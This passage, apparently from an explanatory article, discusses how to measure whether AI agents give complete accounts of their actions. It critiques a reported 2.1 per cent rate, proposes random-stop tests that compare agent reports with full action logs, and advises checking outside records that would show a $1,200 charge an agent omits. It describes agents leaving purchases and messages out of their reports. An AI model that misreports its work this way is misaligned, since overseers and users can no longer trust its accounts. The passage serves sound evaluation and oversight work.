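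OpenAI was measuring its own products, and most of those conversations did not involve an agent that had stopped halfway through a job. The improvement is large, but 2.1 per cent is still about one response in 48, and a long task contains many more steps than that. A more useful test would stop agents at random points, compare each one's report with a full log of its actions, and count the purchases and messages it left out. Few results of this kind seem to have been published. Until there are more, the company would do well to check the agent's account against the outgoing mail, the database log and the card statement, which will show the $1,200 even if the agent leaves it out.
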